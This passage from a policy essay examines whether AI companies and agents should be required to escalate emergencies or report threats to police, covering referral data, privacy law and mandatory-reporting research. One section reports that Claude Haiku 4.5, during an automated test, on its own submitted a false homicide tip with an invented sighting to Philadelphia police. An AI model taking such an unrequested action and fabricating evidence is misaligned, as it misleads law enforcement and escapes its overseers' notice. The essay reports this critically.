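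AI companies report far fewer people to the police. OpenAI made over 200 referrals about possible violence between July and September 2026, or slightly more than two a day. In *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, Rijo (2026) points out that the company did not say which countries received the referrals, how many led to arrests, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots. It has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to saying how many referrals were mistaken.

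Individual cases show some of what happens after a referral, though not always whether the alarm was real. OpenAI told the FBI about a Brazilian farmer who had allegedly discussed killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. The authorities held the farmer for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from the boy. Rijo reports that the farmer's lawyer denies his client is guilty and complains that OpenAI handed over only what the farmer typed, not ChatGPT's replies. If the lawyer is right about the replies, investigators may have lacked the context they needed to tell a plan from a fantasy.

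Anthropic has reported users too. In August 2026 it told San Francisco police about a man who had allegedly claimed to own an AR-15 rifle and to have the company's chief executive "in his sights". He told a newspaper he was joking, and the police neither detained nor charged him, according to *The chatbot murder guide* (2026), an Al Jazeera article reprinted by Dominican Republic Post. Another of Anthropic's reports led deputies in Florida to arrest a woman at home for allegedly threatening to "shoot up" a sheriff's office, according to Constantin's *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (2026). Most people would want the police to look into threats like these, even if the users turned out to be harmless. A count of false alarms should therefore distinguish reasonable reports that came to nothing from reports no careful reviewer would have sent.

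### Burglars, car crashes and skiers

In many American cities, well over 90 percent of the burglar alarms that reach the police are false, often because the owner made a mistake or a sensor malfunctioned. Many cities fine owners who cause repeated false alarms. Salt Lake City went further in 2000 and began requiring a private guard or another witness to find signs of a break-in before it would send officers to a burglar alarm. The police still responded directly to panic alarms, which a person sets off deliberately.

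This policy moved the cost of checking from taxpayers to alarm companies and their customers. A similar rule for AI agents would make the insurer pay an employee to check a flag before anyone called the emergency services. That check would delay help. In a burglary, the delay may let the burglar escape with some property, but a husband with a blocked artery may die. So if a company checks alarms before acting, the agent should still tell the user to call for help in the meantime.

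Since 2018, the European Union has required manufacturers to fit new car models with eCall, which automatically calls 112, the European emergency number, when sensors detect a severe impact. It sends the car's location and opens a voice line between the occupants and an operator. Occupants can also start a call with a button, which is easier to set off by mistake. The voice line makes false alarms quick to resolve, because a driver who pressed the wrong button can say so in seconds. If nobody answers after a severe impact, the operator has a reason to send help.

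In the winter after Apple launched crash detection for phones and watches in 2022, dispatchers in Colorado's ski country received many automatic calls about skiers who had only fallen over or stopped suddenly. The devices sounded a warning and counted down before calling, but people in thick winter clothing often didn't notice. Dispatchers couldn't assume a call was false, so they had to try to reach the skier or ask the ski patrol to look. Apple later adjusted the software.

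The same thing could happen when a company uses a detector in an unfamiliar setting. Software tuned on patients describing their symptoms might flag thousands of insurance customers who mention chest pain while disputing last year's bill. The company would have to measure the false-alarm rate on the messages it receives, since the developer's figure might be far too low.

Unlike a burglar alarm, an AI agent can ask whether the pain is current. If that question removed nine in ten false alarms and kept nearly all the real ones, about half of the remaining alarms in the first column would be real. Customers who do not reply would need a separate rule, because they may have closed the chat or collapsed.

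### The false tip in Philadelphia

Late on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a tip about a real unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. Nobody had asked it to report a crime. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model made up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carried them out, and one of the pages had a tip form. The model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the page contained no description of the killer.

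Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or "submit anything destructive", but had not banned it from submitting forms. The police website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. Anthropic found the tip in its test logs 72 days later, on 28 September, and ended the testing that day. It told the police nine days later, on 7 October, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Anthropic said it had notified them as soon as it finished its technical review. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

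Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says that this and similar cases had minimal real-world impact. That appears to be true of the tip, but mainly because of the spam filter. If detectives had received it, they might have spent days looking for a witness who did not exist. In a statement quoted in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police said that technology companies must take "all appropriate steps" to stop their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

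The tip is poor evidence about how often an emergency detector would make mistakes, because the model wasn't trying to detect emergencies. It is better evidence about the risks of connecting an agent to a public reporting form. The agent didn't need an employee's approval, and its maker didn't notice for ten weeks. The spam filter might have treated a genuine report the same way, so it isn't much reassurance. A gas supplier that gives its agent a restricted interface for reporting leaks should also label each report as coming from software and alert an employee whenever the agent sends one. The employee could then withdraw a mistaken report within minutes.

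### Would a legal duty flood the police?

Critics of a duty to report expect companies to protect themselves by reporting too much. If a company can be fined or sued for withholding a warning but faces no penalty for sending a needless one, its lawyers will tell it to send nearly everything. *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, by Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University, makes this argument about Canada. Diab thinks the police, who already struggle with large volumes of digital evidence, would have to sort real threats from crime novels, role-play and venting.

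Canadian law already requires doctors to report suspected child abuse and banks to report suspicious transactions. Diab argues that AI companies differ because they have to predict behaviour from fragments of language, without knowing a user's psychiatric history, criminal record or access to weapons. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, likewise told Al Jazeera that current models cannot "reliably" tell whether a conversation is hypothetical or likely to lead to harm.

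Emily Laidlaw, who researches cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, told the Canadian Press that requiring companies to report every suspicion is "just not workable" because the police lack the capacity. But she doesn't oppose legislation. In the Lethbridge Herald's *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026), she says the police should investigate serious safety concerns even when a threat is not imminent, and that the difficulty is writing a law that covers those cases without prompting too many reports.

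Mandatory reporting systems can become very large. American law requires online companies to report any child sexual exploitation material they know of to a national clearing house, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). OpenAI sent NCMEC 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*. That is about 700 a day, compared with about two police referrals a day for violence.

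The comparison exaggerates the effect of a legal duty. OpenAI says it may file several reports about the same user or item. An illegal image is also an offence in itself, whereas a violent sentence usually isn't. But this difference supports Diab in one respect, because a large number of reports about ambiguous sentences would be much harder to sort than the same number about images.

False alarms can also harm the people they are about. OpenAI has noted the risk that police will turn up to investigate people who may have broken no law, and Van Dort adds in *Closing the Reporting Gap* that an unexpected visit can startle someone and escalate into serious harm. Futurism quotes critics of OpenAI's referrals who fear that armed officers without de-escalation training will make a mental health crisis worse. A malicious user could also pose as someone else and type threats to get police to raid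 that person's home, a practice known as swatting.

These are good reasons not to send police based on a software flag alone. They apply much less to a duty to advise the user or alert an employee.

### Can trained people filter the alarms?

Supporters of a duty reply that trained people can screen reports before the police see them. Van Dort proposes a tipline similar to NCMEC's. Companies would send it content that their software had flagged as a serious threat, and experts would decide whether to involve the police. This would relieve companies of the hardest decisions. Others have suggested that an independent digital safety commission screen the reports in Canada. Banks there already report suspicious transactions to a national agency, which decides what to pass on.

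Human review would help, up to a point. Suppose reviewers recognise 90 percent of the real emergencies the detector sends them and wrongly pass on 2 percent of the false alarms. In the first column of the table, they would refer 855 real cases and about 200 false ones, so roughly four in five referrals would be real. When only one message in 100,000 is an emergency, they would refer eight or nine real cases and still about 200 false ones, so only about one referral in 24 would be real. Even good reviewers would send the police mostly false alarms about the rarest dangers, which probably include mass shootings.

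Screening also causes more emergencies to be missed. In the first column, the detector overlooks 50 emergencies and the reviewers reject another 95, so nearly three times as many go without help. The calculation also depends on the reviewers recognising cases the software cannot. If both read the same ambiguous paragraph, the reviewers may make many of the same mistakes. Diab objects to a triage agency because it would still be working from fragments of language.

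Reviewers judge alarms better when they can gather more information. An insurer's employee can ring the customer and ask how the husband is. An investigator at an AI company usually can't question a user about a threat without alerting them, but the police can check their own records. In the Tumbler Ridge case, by Diab's account, the police had answered several mental health calls at the shooter's home and had once seized firearms there, which they returned after the owner petitioned for them. Diab concludes that OpenAI knew much less than the professionals did. That is true, but it is also a reason to tell them, since the conversations might have meant more to officers who knew about the guns.

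Suppose one in 50 people with a history like that is dangerous. Among 1,000 of them, the same detector would correctly flag 19 and wrongly flag about ten, so most of its alarms would be real. A screening body with access to police records could therefore do much better than one that only read chats, but it would also hold very sensitive information about people who had committed no crime.

If companies don't pay for the screening of reports they send to a public tipline, they have little reason to improve their detectors. A regulator could charge them for reports that no reasonable reviewer would have sent, much as cities fine the owners of faulty burglar alarms. The charge should not apply to every report that turns out to be a false alarm, because companies would then stop sending borderline cases. The account that OpenAI banned in June 2025 was a borderline case under the company's rules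 at the time.

### Different thresholds for different responses

Missing an emergency is usually worse than raising a false alarm, but how much worse depends on the response. Advising someone with heartburn to call an ambulance if the pain continues takes a few seconds of their time and may worry them, while someone having a heart attack could die without that advice. A duty to give such advice can therefore reasonably allow hundreds of false alarms for each real emergency. It should not lead to an emergency number in every reply, because customers would soon stop reading it.

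The company's budget is the main limit on how often an agent can escalate to an employee. The clinic's agent should escalate the case of the drowsy baby even if it suspects that the parent has just woken him from a nap. The threshold should be even lower for a smell of gas, because a leak can kill the neighbours as well as the customer, and gas emergency services exist to check reports that often turn out to be minor.

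The case for caution is strongest when a company would be sending the police to someone who hasn't asked for them. In those cases, a legislature could require human review and a specific reason to believe the threat is real. It could waive both requirements when an agent tells a customer to leave a house that smells of gas.

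## Whether a duty would require monitoring private conversations

To find the rare message that describes an emergency, a company has to examine every message. Privacy advocates object to this even if the company never calls the police, because most of the people whose messages it examines are in no danger and threaten nobody. They are mainly concerned with chatbots like ChatGPT, to which people write things they might not tell a friend. The objection applies differently to an agent that answers an insurer's or a gas supplier's customers.

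### The objection in Canada

After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, Canadian ministers threatened to make AI companies report more of what their users write. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, opposed this in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*. He accepts that companies need to monitor and escalate some activity, and that in hindsight a report would have been better than a ban. But he distinguishes rules about what a chatbot tells people from rules that make a company watch what people tell the chatbot. He thinks the second kind would spread to companies that carry people's texts and emails or store their documents, because the same reasoning would apply to them.

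Geist would first require companies to publish their standards for escalating a case and how many disclosures they make to the police each year. The government could set uniform standards if the companies' own proved too strict. He would judge a company by its processes and whether it followed them. This test is fair to the employees who reviewed the account, but it would excuse a company that followed a bad standard.

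Geist argues in *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI* that a prompt is also more like a private message than a public post, because only the user and the provider normally see it. Canada's previous online harms bill, C-63, excluded private messaging and did not require companies to search for harmful content. The government had added these safeguards after critics attacked a 2021 proposal for proactive monitoring and rapid reports to the police.

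Hannaford (2026), writing for the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian legal advocacy group, makes the same complaint about the crisis rule in Bill C-34: "A system cannot reliably identify every problematic conversation without scrutinizing all conversations." He expects people to avoid asking about terrorism, crime or mental illness, even for good reasons, if they know that software might interrupt or report them. The police might also receive conversations that they would otherwise need a judge's permission to obtain. In a related objection to a separate bill on police access to data, the research group Citizen Lab and the Canadian Civil Liberties Association (2026) argue that a third party's consent cannot make a police search constitutional.

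In an earlier paper, Hannaford (2026) recommends requiring warrants for all state access to personal data and limiting access to serious, imminent and credible threats. That is close to the threshold OpenAI used when it decided not to report the shooter's account. With such a threshold, companies will sometimes fail to report warnings like this one. The position is still defensible, since a looser threshold would also expose harmless users, and nobody has published a figure for how many.

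In *The push to regulate chatbots after Tumbler Ridge is raising privacy fears* (Osman, 2026), Taylor Owen of McGill University, who advises the government on online safety, replies that companies already monitor conversations and the public doesn't know how. He is right that a duty would not introduce monitoring at a company like OpenAI. But a broad legal duty could take away a company's current options to stop scanning or to advertise that it never started. Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner of Ontario, told Osman that governments able to demand personal information will always find a reason to demand it.

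### Lior's reply

Lior replies first that AI companies owe users less confidentiality than therapists owe patients. Some scholars want to treat technology companies as "information fiduciaries", with a duty of loyalty to the people whose data they hold, but this idea has not caught on. She would also limit the duty to flagged conversations, and she expects companies to reassure users who care about privacy by making all others inaccessible.

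The limit is a good answer where a company already scans conversations. Acting on the flag on Van Rootselaar's account, for example, would have required no extra scanning. The point about confidentiality is weaker, because users may expect more privacy than the law gives them. Character.AI's chatbot told users who asked that it was "a safe, confidential space", according to a US Justice Department filing described in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026). The company's privacy policy, however, suggested that it could sell at least some chat histories.

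Character.AI is in bankruptcy, and its users' conversations might be sold. Any duty that makes companies store conversations to look for warning signs over several weeks carries this risk. Creditors, hackers or a government with other purposes could later want the stored messages.

### Choosing not to look

Lior's limited duty would not apply to a company that flags nothing. A company could therefore reduce its legal risk by knowing less, as it could under any duty that depends on knowledge. If the duty also covered emergencies the company didn't know about, it would have to examine everyone's conversations, including those of people who chose it for its privacy.

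A duty based on knowledge can leave companies to decide whether to monitor. American law, for example, requires them to report child sexual abuse material they know about but not to search for it. NCMEC, which receives the reports, counted 267 from Apple in 2023 and more than 30 million from Meta's services. The two companies run very different services, so the gap does not measure their effort. But after privacy advocates objected, Apple had also abandoned a plan to scan photos that users upload to its cloud storage, as the law allowed.

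Lior thinks courts would reject wilful blindness, which means deliberately avoiding knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court held that defendants are wilfully blind only if they believe that a fact very probably exists and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A company had copied a competitor's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The court treated this as knowledge of the patent, but said carelessness would not have been enough.

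A chatbot company that told its staff never to open repeated flags about one user would probably meet both conditions. A gas supplier that never set up a scan probably would not, because it knows that some customers will mention leaks but not that any particular customer has. A federal appeals court drew this distinction in *Tiffany v. eBay* (2010). It held that knowing some sellers listed fake jewellery was not enough to make eBay responsible for particular counterfeits. The result could have been different if eBay had suspected particular listings and deliberately avoided checking them.

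The same court later held, in *Viacom v. YouTube* (2012), that wilful blindness can count as knowledge even under a copyright law that doesn't require websites to monitor their users. Courts could take the same approach to AI companies, punishing them for ignoring a specific warning without requiring them to watch everyone.

The "should have known" standard works better for a company that never looks at its users' conversations, because nobody has to prove that the company deliberately avoided knowing. The standard can require less of a private diary app, whose users have good reason to expect that nobody will read their entries.

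Companies may also avoid knowledge by keeping no records. *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department told prosecutors in a memo on 3 December 2026 to consider whether a company's records allow a reliable account of what its AI did. The memo mentions zero data retention, under which the provider of an AI model does not store prompts and replies. The memo creates no new legal obligations.

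Courts should be slow to treat zero retention as wilful blindness, because it protects privacy and does not stop an agent from recognising an emergency. An insurer's claims agent can detect a mention of chest pain while composing its reply, and the model's provider can delete the text afterwards. The insurer would need to keep only a short record and a sample of unflagged messages, which a good escalation rule would require anyway.

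### Laws that require or permit reports without a search

The table compares four rules for companies that come across dangerous information: section 2258A of title 18 of the US Code, on child sexual abuse material; section 2702(b)(8) of the same title, part of the Stored Communications Act; section 164.512(j) of the HIPAA medical privacy regulations; and the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA).

| Rule | Trigger | Disclosure | Duty to search? |
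|---|---|---|---|
| Section 2258A | An online provider actually knows of apparent child sexual abuse material | Required, to NCMEC | No |
| Section 2702(b)(8) | A provider believes in good faith that an emergency threatens death or serious injury and disclosure can't wait | Permitted, to a government body | No |
| HIPAA, section 164.512(j) | A health insurer or clinic believes in good faith that disclosure is necessary to prevent or reduce a serious and imminent threat | Permitted, to someone who can help, including the target | No |
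| DSA, article 18 | A hosting service becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety | Required, to the police or judicial authorities | No; article 8 bans general monitoring duties |

None of these rules requires a company to look for danger. The two American permissions allow a company to report danger but don't require it to, so privacy law is a poor excuse for staying silent. HIPAA presumes good faith when an insurer relies on a credible account from someone who appears to know the facts, as the woman with the chest-pain message does. The insurer could probably also rely on a separate HIPAA rule that allows sharing information for a patient's treatment.

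The emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act covers only disclosures to the government, so a company could not use it to warn a threatened person directly. This limit may not matter for ChatGPT, since Judge Corley found that OpenAI had failed to show that the act applies. It probably doesn't matter for the gas supplier either, because a federal court held in 2005 that JetBlue did not become a communications provider under the act just by running a website where customers could book flights.

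Article 18 of the DSA is the closest of the four to the duty Lior wants. It applies when a crime is "likely to take place", even if the danger isn't immediate, and it has no exception for companies that ban the user instead. But chest pain, a fever and a smell of gas are not suspected crimes, so it would not cover the three messages.

It is also unclear whether an AI agent is a hosting service. The DSA defines hosting as storing information that a user provides, at the user's request. ChatGPT stores what users type in a history they can return to, which fits the definition reasonably well. But people use ChatGPT mainly to get answers, which the company's own software writes. The gas supplier's agent fits the definition even less well. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that Uber's app was part of a transport service, so the rules for online services did not cover it. By similar reasoning,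 the supplier's chat window is part of its gas business.

An agent that falls outside the definition has no duty under article 18, but its users lose the protection of article 8, which bans general monitoring. A member state could then require the supplier to examine every message, although data protection law would still apply.

### Searching for the government

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government, not by private companies, so a company that chooses to scan messages can usually give the police what it finds. If a law requires the scanning, however, a court may treat the company's scans as government searches.

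*United States v. Ackerman* (2016) shows how a private body can count as part of the government. A filter at the email provider AOL flagged one of four images attached to an email as matching known child sexual abuse material. AOL forwarded the email to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), where an analyst opened it and viewed all four attachments without a warrant. NCMEC is legally a private non-profit organisation, but a federal appeals court held that it was a government entity because of the special powers and duties Congress had given it, or alternatively that it had acted as the government's agent. The court also held that opening the email was a search, because AOL had not opened it and NCMEC could learn things from it that AOL had not known.

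The decision concerned NCMEC, not AOL. Another appeals court had held in *United States v. Richardson* (2010) that the duty to report did not make AOL a government agent, because the law left AOL free not to search. Section 2258A therefore protects prosecutions as well as privacy by not requiring companies to search. A law requiring AI companies to scan for threats and report them to the police would remove that protection, which is roughly what Yahoo's security chief fears.

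Such a law could be constitutional. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment applied to drug tests that private railways carried out under federal rules, but it upheld the tests without requiring warrants because of the need for safe trains. A legislature could similarly argue that monitoring is needed to prevent murders, but the railway rules covered workers in dangerous jobs, while this law would cover everyone who uses a chatbot. If the argument failed, a court might exclude the conversation as evidence at a would-be killer's trial.

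The problem is much smaller if the law doesn't require the agent to send information to the authorities. If the triage agent only has to tell a parent to call an ambulance, or alert the clinic's own nurse, the government gets no information to use against anyone.

Section 8 of Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms provides a similar protection. The government's Charter Statement on the current bill, Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), lists section 8 among the main rights the bill engages. It explains that a law authorising a search must balance privacy against the state's interest, and intrude "no more than reasonably necessary". Such statements inform Parliament and are not legal opinions on whether a bill is constitutional.

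The previous bill was easier to defend on this point. The free-expression analysis in Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-63* (2024) counted it in that bill's favour that companies did not have to search for harmful content or deal with private messages. The new bill, House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), keeps both safeguards but makes them less useful for chatbots. The private-messaging exclusion covers social media and other online services but not chatbots. The clause on searching covers only seven defined categories of "harmful content", and a user's own suicidal thoughts don't fit any of them. A chatbot can't interrupt a conversation about suicide unless software has examined what the user wrote, so Hannaford is right that the crisis rule depends on examining everyone's messages.

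The bill does not require companies to tell the police about threats, but a new commission would have to issue guidelines on when they should. Hannaford cites *R. v. Duarte* (1990), in which the Supreme Court of Canada held that the state cannot use intermediaries to get around section 8. He also cites *R. v. Spencer* (2014), which required the police to get a warrant for an internet subscriber's details even if the provider was willing to hand them over. But *Spencer* preserved the police's power to act without a warrant to prevent imminent bodily harm, so guidelines limited to urgent threats would be easier to defend under section 8 than guidelines that encouraged companies to report borderline ones.

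The government also needs to consider less intrusive options. Geist (2026) argues in *Making the Case Against Its Own Bill* that the Charter Statement undermines the bill's social media ban for under-16s by identifying milder measures that could address the same risks. The same reasoning would favour referring a suicidal user to a crisis line within the chat over reporting them to the police.

### Messages written to the company

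The woman in the chest-pain message wanted her insurer to read what she wrote. The insurer's agent has to process the sentence about her husband to answer her at all, so a duty to notice that sentence would not require access to any more of her private information. We would not call it surveillance if a human claims clerk read the whole message. The case is even clearer for the triage agent, because the parent wants the clinic to check the message for signs of danger.

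Escalation also reveals less here than it does with a chatbot. Telling the woman to call an ambulance discloses nothing to anyone else, and passing the case to an employee keeps the information within the company she chose to tell. Calling the emergency services discloses only what they need to help. In *R. v. Marakah* (2017), the Supreme Court of Canada held that people can keep a reasonable expectation of privacy in texts they have sent, even on the recipient's phone. That decision limits what the police may search, but it doesn't stop a recipient from reporting an emergency.

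A customer might still leave out a remark about chest pain or suicide if she worries that it could affect her family's premiums or a later claim, and then the agent can't help. A law that requires insurers to recognise emergencies should therefore forbid them to use emergency flags for pricing, marketing or refusing claims. It could also limit the duty to the current conversation. An agent can recognise chest pain, a drowsy baby or a smell of gas without months of old messages, though it might need them to recognise that someone is slowly planning an attack.

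The privacy objection still applies in full when an agent reads material that was never meant for the company running it, as when a personal assistant sorts its user's email. A duty to report dangers found there would amount to a duty to search private correspondence. Legislators could instead require the assistant to alert only its user. If the user's sister writes that she has taken an overdose, the assistant should immediately show him the email and tell him to call an ambulance.

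## Whether legal duties change behaviour

A duty to rescue or escalate is worth having only if it changes what people or companies do. Researchers have studied how legal duties affect bystanders, therapists and people who work with children, and found quite different results for each group.

### Counting rescues

The law professor David Hyman spent more than four years studying how often Americans rescue strangers, and published the results as *Rescue Without Law* (2006). He wrote in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Duty To Rescue, or How Kind Are Strangers?* that the debate had assumed failures to rescue were common. He searched news reports and other sources for cases where someone could safely have helped and didn't, and counted rescues using the records of the Carnegie Hero Fund, the American Red Cross and about 20 other organisations that give awards to rescuers. He found yearly averages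 of 1.7 failures to rescue, 263 dangerous rescues and 1,003 safe ones, according to the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Ordinary heroes abound, expansive study of U.S. rescues shows*.

That is about 740 rescues for every failure. Rescue statutes require only safe help, so leaving out the dangerous rescues gives a fairer ratio of about 590 to one. Neither ratio is a true rate, because failures to rescue rarely reach the news. Without the bank's cameras, nobody would have known about the four customers in Essen. Hyman must have missed many rescues too, since most people who help never get an award.

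He also looked at Vermont, Rhode Island and Minnesota, the three states that then had a general duty to rescue. According to ABA Journal's *Proposed Florida law resurrects the debate around the legal duty to help*, he found no failures to rescue and no prosecutions there, and in two of the states the law had not affected rates of accidental death or non-rescue.

These numbers are too small to show that rescue statutes do nothing. The three states have about 2 percent of the American population. If the whole country has 1.7 known failures to rescue a year, these states would have about one every 25 to 30 years, with or without a statute. A single prevented death would also be undetectable among the hundreds of accidental deaths that even a small state records each year.

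Hyman's figures on the danger to rescuers are more informative. At least 78 Americans a year die trying to save someone, while only about one dies because a bystander failed to help. He fears that more rescuers would die if the law required people to attempt rescues. In ATTN:'s *The Legal Loophole That Let a Group of Teens Watch a Man* (2017), he called a duty to notify a professional rescuer "much more defensible" than a duty to assist. His main objection doesn't apply to AI agents, because they don't risk their lives in a rescue, and the duty he finds easier to defend is close to a duty to escalate.

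In *Bystander Legislation*, Guiora and Dyer argue that bystanders should have a legal duty to dial 911, but not to do anything more. They supported a Utah bill that would have punished failure to call with up to six months in prison, a $1,000 fine, or both. Utah's legislature rejected it twice. Critics told them that states rarely enforce such laws and that fear of prosecution doesn't make people act. Ken Levy, a law professor at Louisiana State University, told the ABA Journal that a rescue law has "aspirational value" because it gives a moral obligation the government's endorsement. That may be a good reason to pass a law for citizens, but an AI claims agent won't behave differently unless someone changes its training or instructions.

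### Did the duty to warn increase homicides?

Therapists are easier to study than bystanders because they know about their duty to warn and face lawsuits if they ignore it. In *Doing Their Duty*, Edwards (2014) examined the laws that followed *Tarasoff* and found that a mandatory duty to warn increased homicides. Edwards's dissertation, *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law* (2011), included an earlier version of the study that put the increase at about 5 percent.

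States adopted these laws in different years, so Edwards could compare each state with itself before and after the change, using the other states to allow for national trends. In simplified form, the model is:

ln(*h*) = α*m* + β*d* + controls + state effect + year effect + error

Here *h* is a state's homicide rate in a given year, mostly from death certificates between 1981 and 2003. The variable *m* is 1 if therapists had to warn and 0 otherwise, and *d* is 1 if the law merely allowed them to. The controls include unemployment, police spending, suicide rates and other crimes. The estimate of α was about 0.05, or roughly 5 percent more homicides under a mandatory duty. The estimate of β was too imprecise to show any effect.

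Edwards suggests that the duty reduces treatment that would have prevented violence. Patients who know about the duty may hide violent thoughts or avoid therapy, while therapists who fear liability may turn away dangerous patients or avoid asking about violence. In one survey Edwards cites, 25 percent of therapists said patients had become more reluctant to discuss violent thoughts. But Edwards points out that therapists had an interest in criticising a law that exposed them to lawsuits. The homicide figures also can't show which of these explanations is right.

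Several checks supported the result. The laws generally did not predict car theft, robbery or manslaughter, which they might have done if they had merely coincided with a general rise in crime. The effect was also larger when Edwards excluded killings by strangers, whose victims a therapist could hardly have warned.

There are still reasons to doubt this estimate. Edwards cites a British estimate that people with recent contact with mental health services commit about 10 percent of homicides. If the American share was similar and the whole increase came from this group, homicides by this group would have risen by about half. That is a very large effect for a rule that many patients know only from a consent form. Many of the laws also date from the 1980s, when crack cocaine was spreading, and Edwards had only rough measures of its use. Econometricians have since shown that models like Edwards's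 can give misleading estimates when states adopt a law at different times and its effect changes over time, because early adopters then serve as the comparison for later ones.

The study is a good reason not to assume that a duty to warn saves lives, but it doesn't establish that such a duty causes deaths.

### Reporting child abuse in Western Australia

In 2009 Western Australia began requiring doctors, nurses, midwives, teachers and police officers to report suspected child sexual abuse. *Impact of a New Mandatory Reporting Law on Reporting and Identification of Child Sexual Abuse* (Ben Mathews and colleagues, 2016) compares reports by these professionals before and after the change.

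| Yearly average | 2006–08, before the law | 2009–12, after the law |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 662 | 2,448 |
| Investigations | 451 | 1,363 |
| Confirmed cases | 160 | 327 |

This duty seems to have changed behaviour. Reports almost quadrupled and confirmed cases doubled, although the share of reports that were confirmed fell from 24 to 13 percent. Of the roughly 1,800 additional reports a year, about one in eleven was confirmed. Many people would accept that ratio when the reports concern child sexual abuse, even though an investigation can be very distressing for an innocent family.

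The study has no comparison state, so growing public awareness may explain part of the increase. It also doesn't show whether the children were safer afterwards. The authorities investigated a smaller share of reports in the first two years, which suggests that the law created more work than they had planned for, but the share later recovered. A legislature that requires clinics to escalate urgent messages should therefore expect a rush at the start and give the clinics time to hire nurses before the duty begins.

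The contrast with rescue statutes is probably due largely to who holds the duty. Teachers and nurses meet children every day, can be trained to recognise abuse, and know which office to call. A passer-by may face one emergency in a lifetime and may never have heard of the statute. In these respects, a clinic that runs a triage agent is much more like a teacher than a passer-by.

### The seizure over the intercom

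Even people who want to help sometimes fail to when others are present. John Darley and Bibb Latané demonstrated this bystander effect in a 1968 experiment with students in New York. Each student sat alone in a room and talked over an intercom about the problems of college life, supposedly with one or more other students. The other voices were recordings. In one, a man mentioned that he was prone to seizures, and later began to stammer, choke and ask for help. Darley and Latané measured whether the student left the room to report the seizure, and how quickly.

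| Other bystanders the student believed were listening | Reported it before the seizure ended | Average time to respond | Chance that at least one person would report it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| One | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| Four | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The students who did nothing were still concerned about the victim. Many had trembling hands and asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané concluded that responsibility had become diffused, because each student could think somebody else was already getting help.

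The last column is a hypothetical case in which all the bystanders are real and each acts independently at the rate Darley and Latané observed. The victim's chance of getting help then hardly depends on group size. But real bystanders who can see each other don't act independently, so researchers also needed to look at real incidents.

In *Would I Be Helped?* (2020), Richard Philpot and colleagues studied security footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander intervened in 91 percent of them, and help was more likely when more people were present. Each person may still have been less likely to act in a crowd, but the victim usually needed help from only one or two people. These were arguments and fights in the street, so the result may not apply to quieter emergencies, such as an old man lying in a bank lobby.

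### Which findings apply to AI agents?

Hyman's results suggest that a legal duty would change little, because most people help without one. That reasoning doesn't apply to software, which has no instinct to help. Some companies voluntarily design their software to help, as Anthropic did when it told Claude to give basic safety information whatever the deployer's instructions. But a customer who smells gas can't know whether such a company built the gas supplier's agent.

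The bystander effect describes the companies better than the agent, because usually only one agent is answering the message. The developer may assume that the gas supplier has tested the agent for reports of leaks, while the supplier assumes that the developer has. Splitting the work among several agents could cause a similar failure. If one agent summarises messages for another that books appointments, the summary might omit the smell of gas.

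Legal deterrence should work better on companies than on bystanders. For Vermont's rescue law to change behaviour, thousands of people would have to know about it and remember it in an emergency. A gas supplier needs only one lawyer to read a new rule and one engineer to change the agent's instructions, which could change how the agent responds in every later conversation. An overly cautious instruction would affect those conversations just as quickly.

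Edwards's two explanations for the rise in homicides apply to some emergencies more than others. A user who has violent fantasies may stop confiding in a chatbot that could report them, but a customer has no reason to hide a smell of gas. A company that bans worrying users or programs its chatbot to change the subject would be acting like a therapist who turns away dangerous patients. The ban on the Tumbler Ridge shooter's first account showed that this may protect the company without protecting anyone else.

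A duty can also discourage people from correcting their mistakes. Volokh (1999), in *Duties to Rescue and the Anticooperative Effects of Law*, objects to dividing people into Good Samaritans who help and Bad Samaritans who don't, because a witness who fails to call the police immediately may still come forward the next day. If the law has made the delay a crime, that witness may stay silent. Similarly, a gas supplier might find in its logs that its AI agent overlooked a leak last night. A manager might not ring the customer if doing so meant admitting to a violation. A law could avoid this by reducing the penalty for companies that find a missed emergency themselves and act on it at once.

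### How companies have reacted so far

It is too early to measure how the companion chatbot laws have affected companies. Only New York's and California's are in force, and California will not receive its first yearly counts of crisis referrals until July 2027. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of chatbots before and after either law. The available evidence is a few business decisions, each with several possible causes.

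Character.AI is the clearest example of a company giving up risky customers. In October 2025, about two weeks after California enacted SB 243, the company announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. But families had already sued it over the deaths of teenagers, regulators were asking questions, and US senators had just proposed banning AI companions for minors. SB 243's requirement to refer suicidal users to a crisis line was probably a small part of the decision, since complying would have cost the company much less than losing every teenage user.

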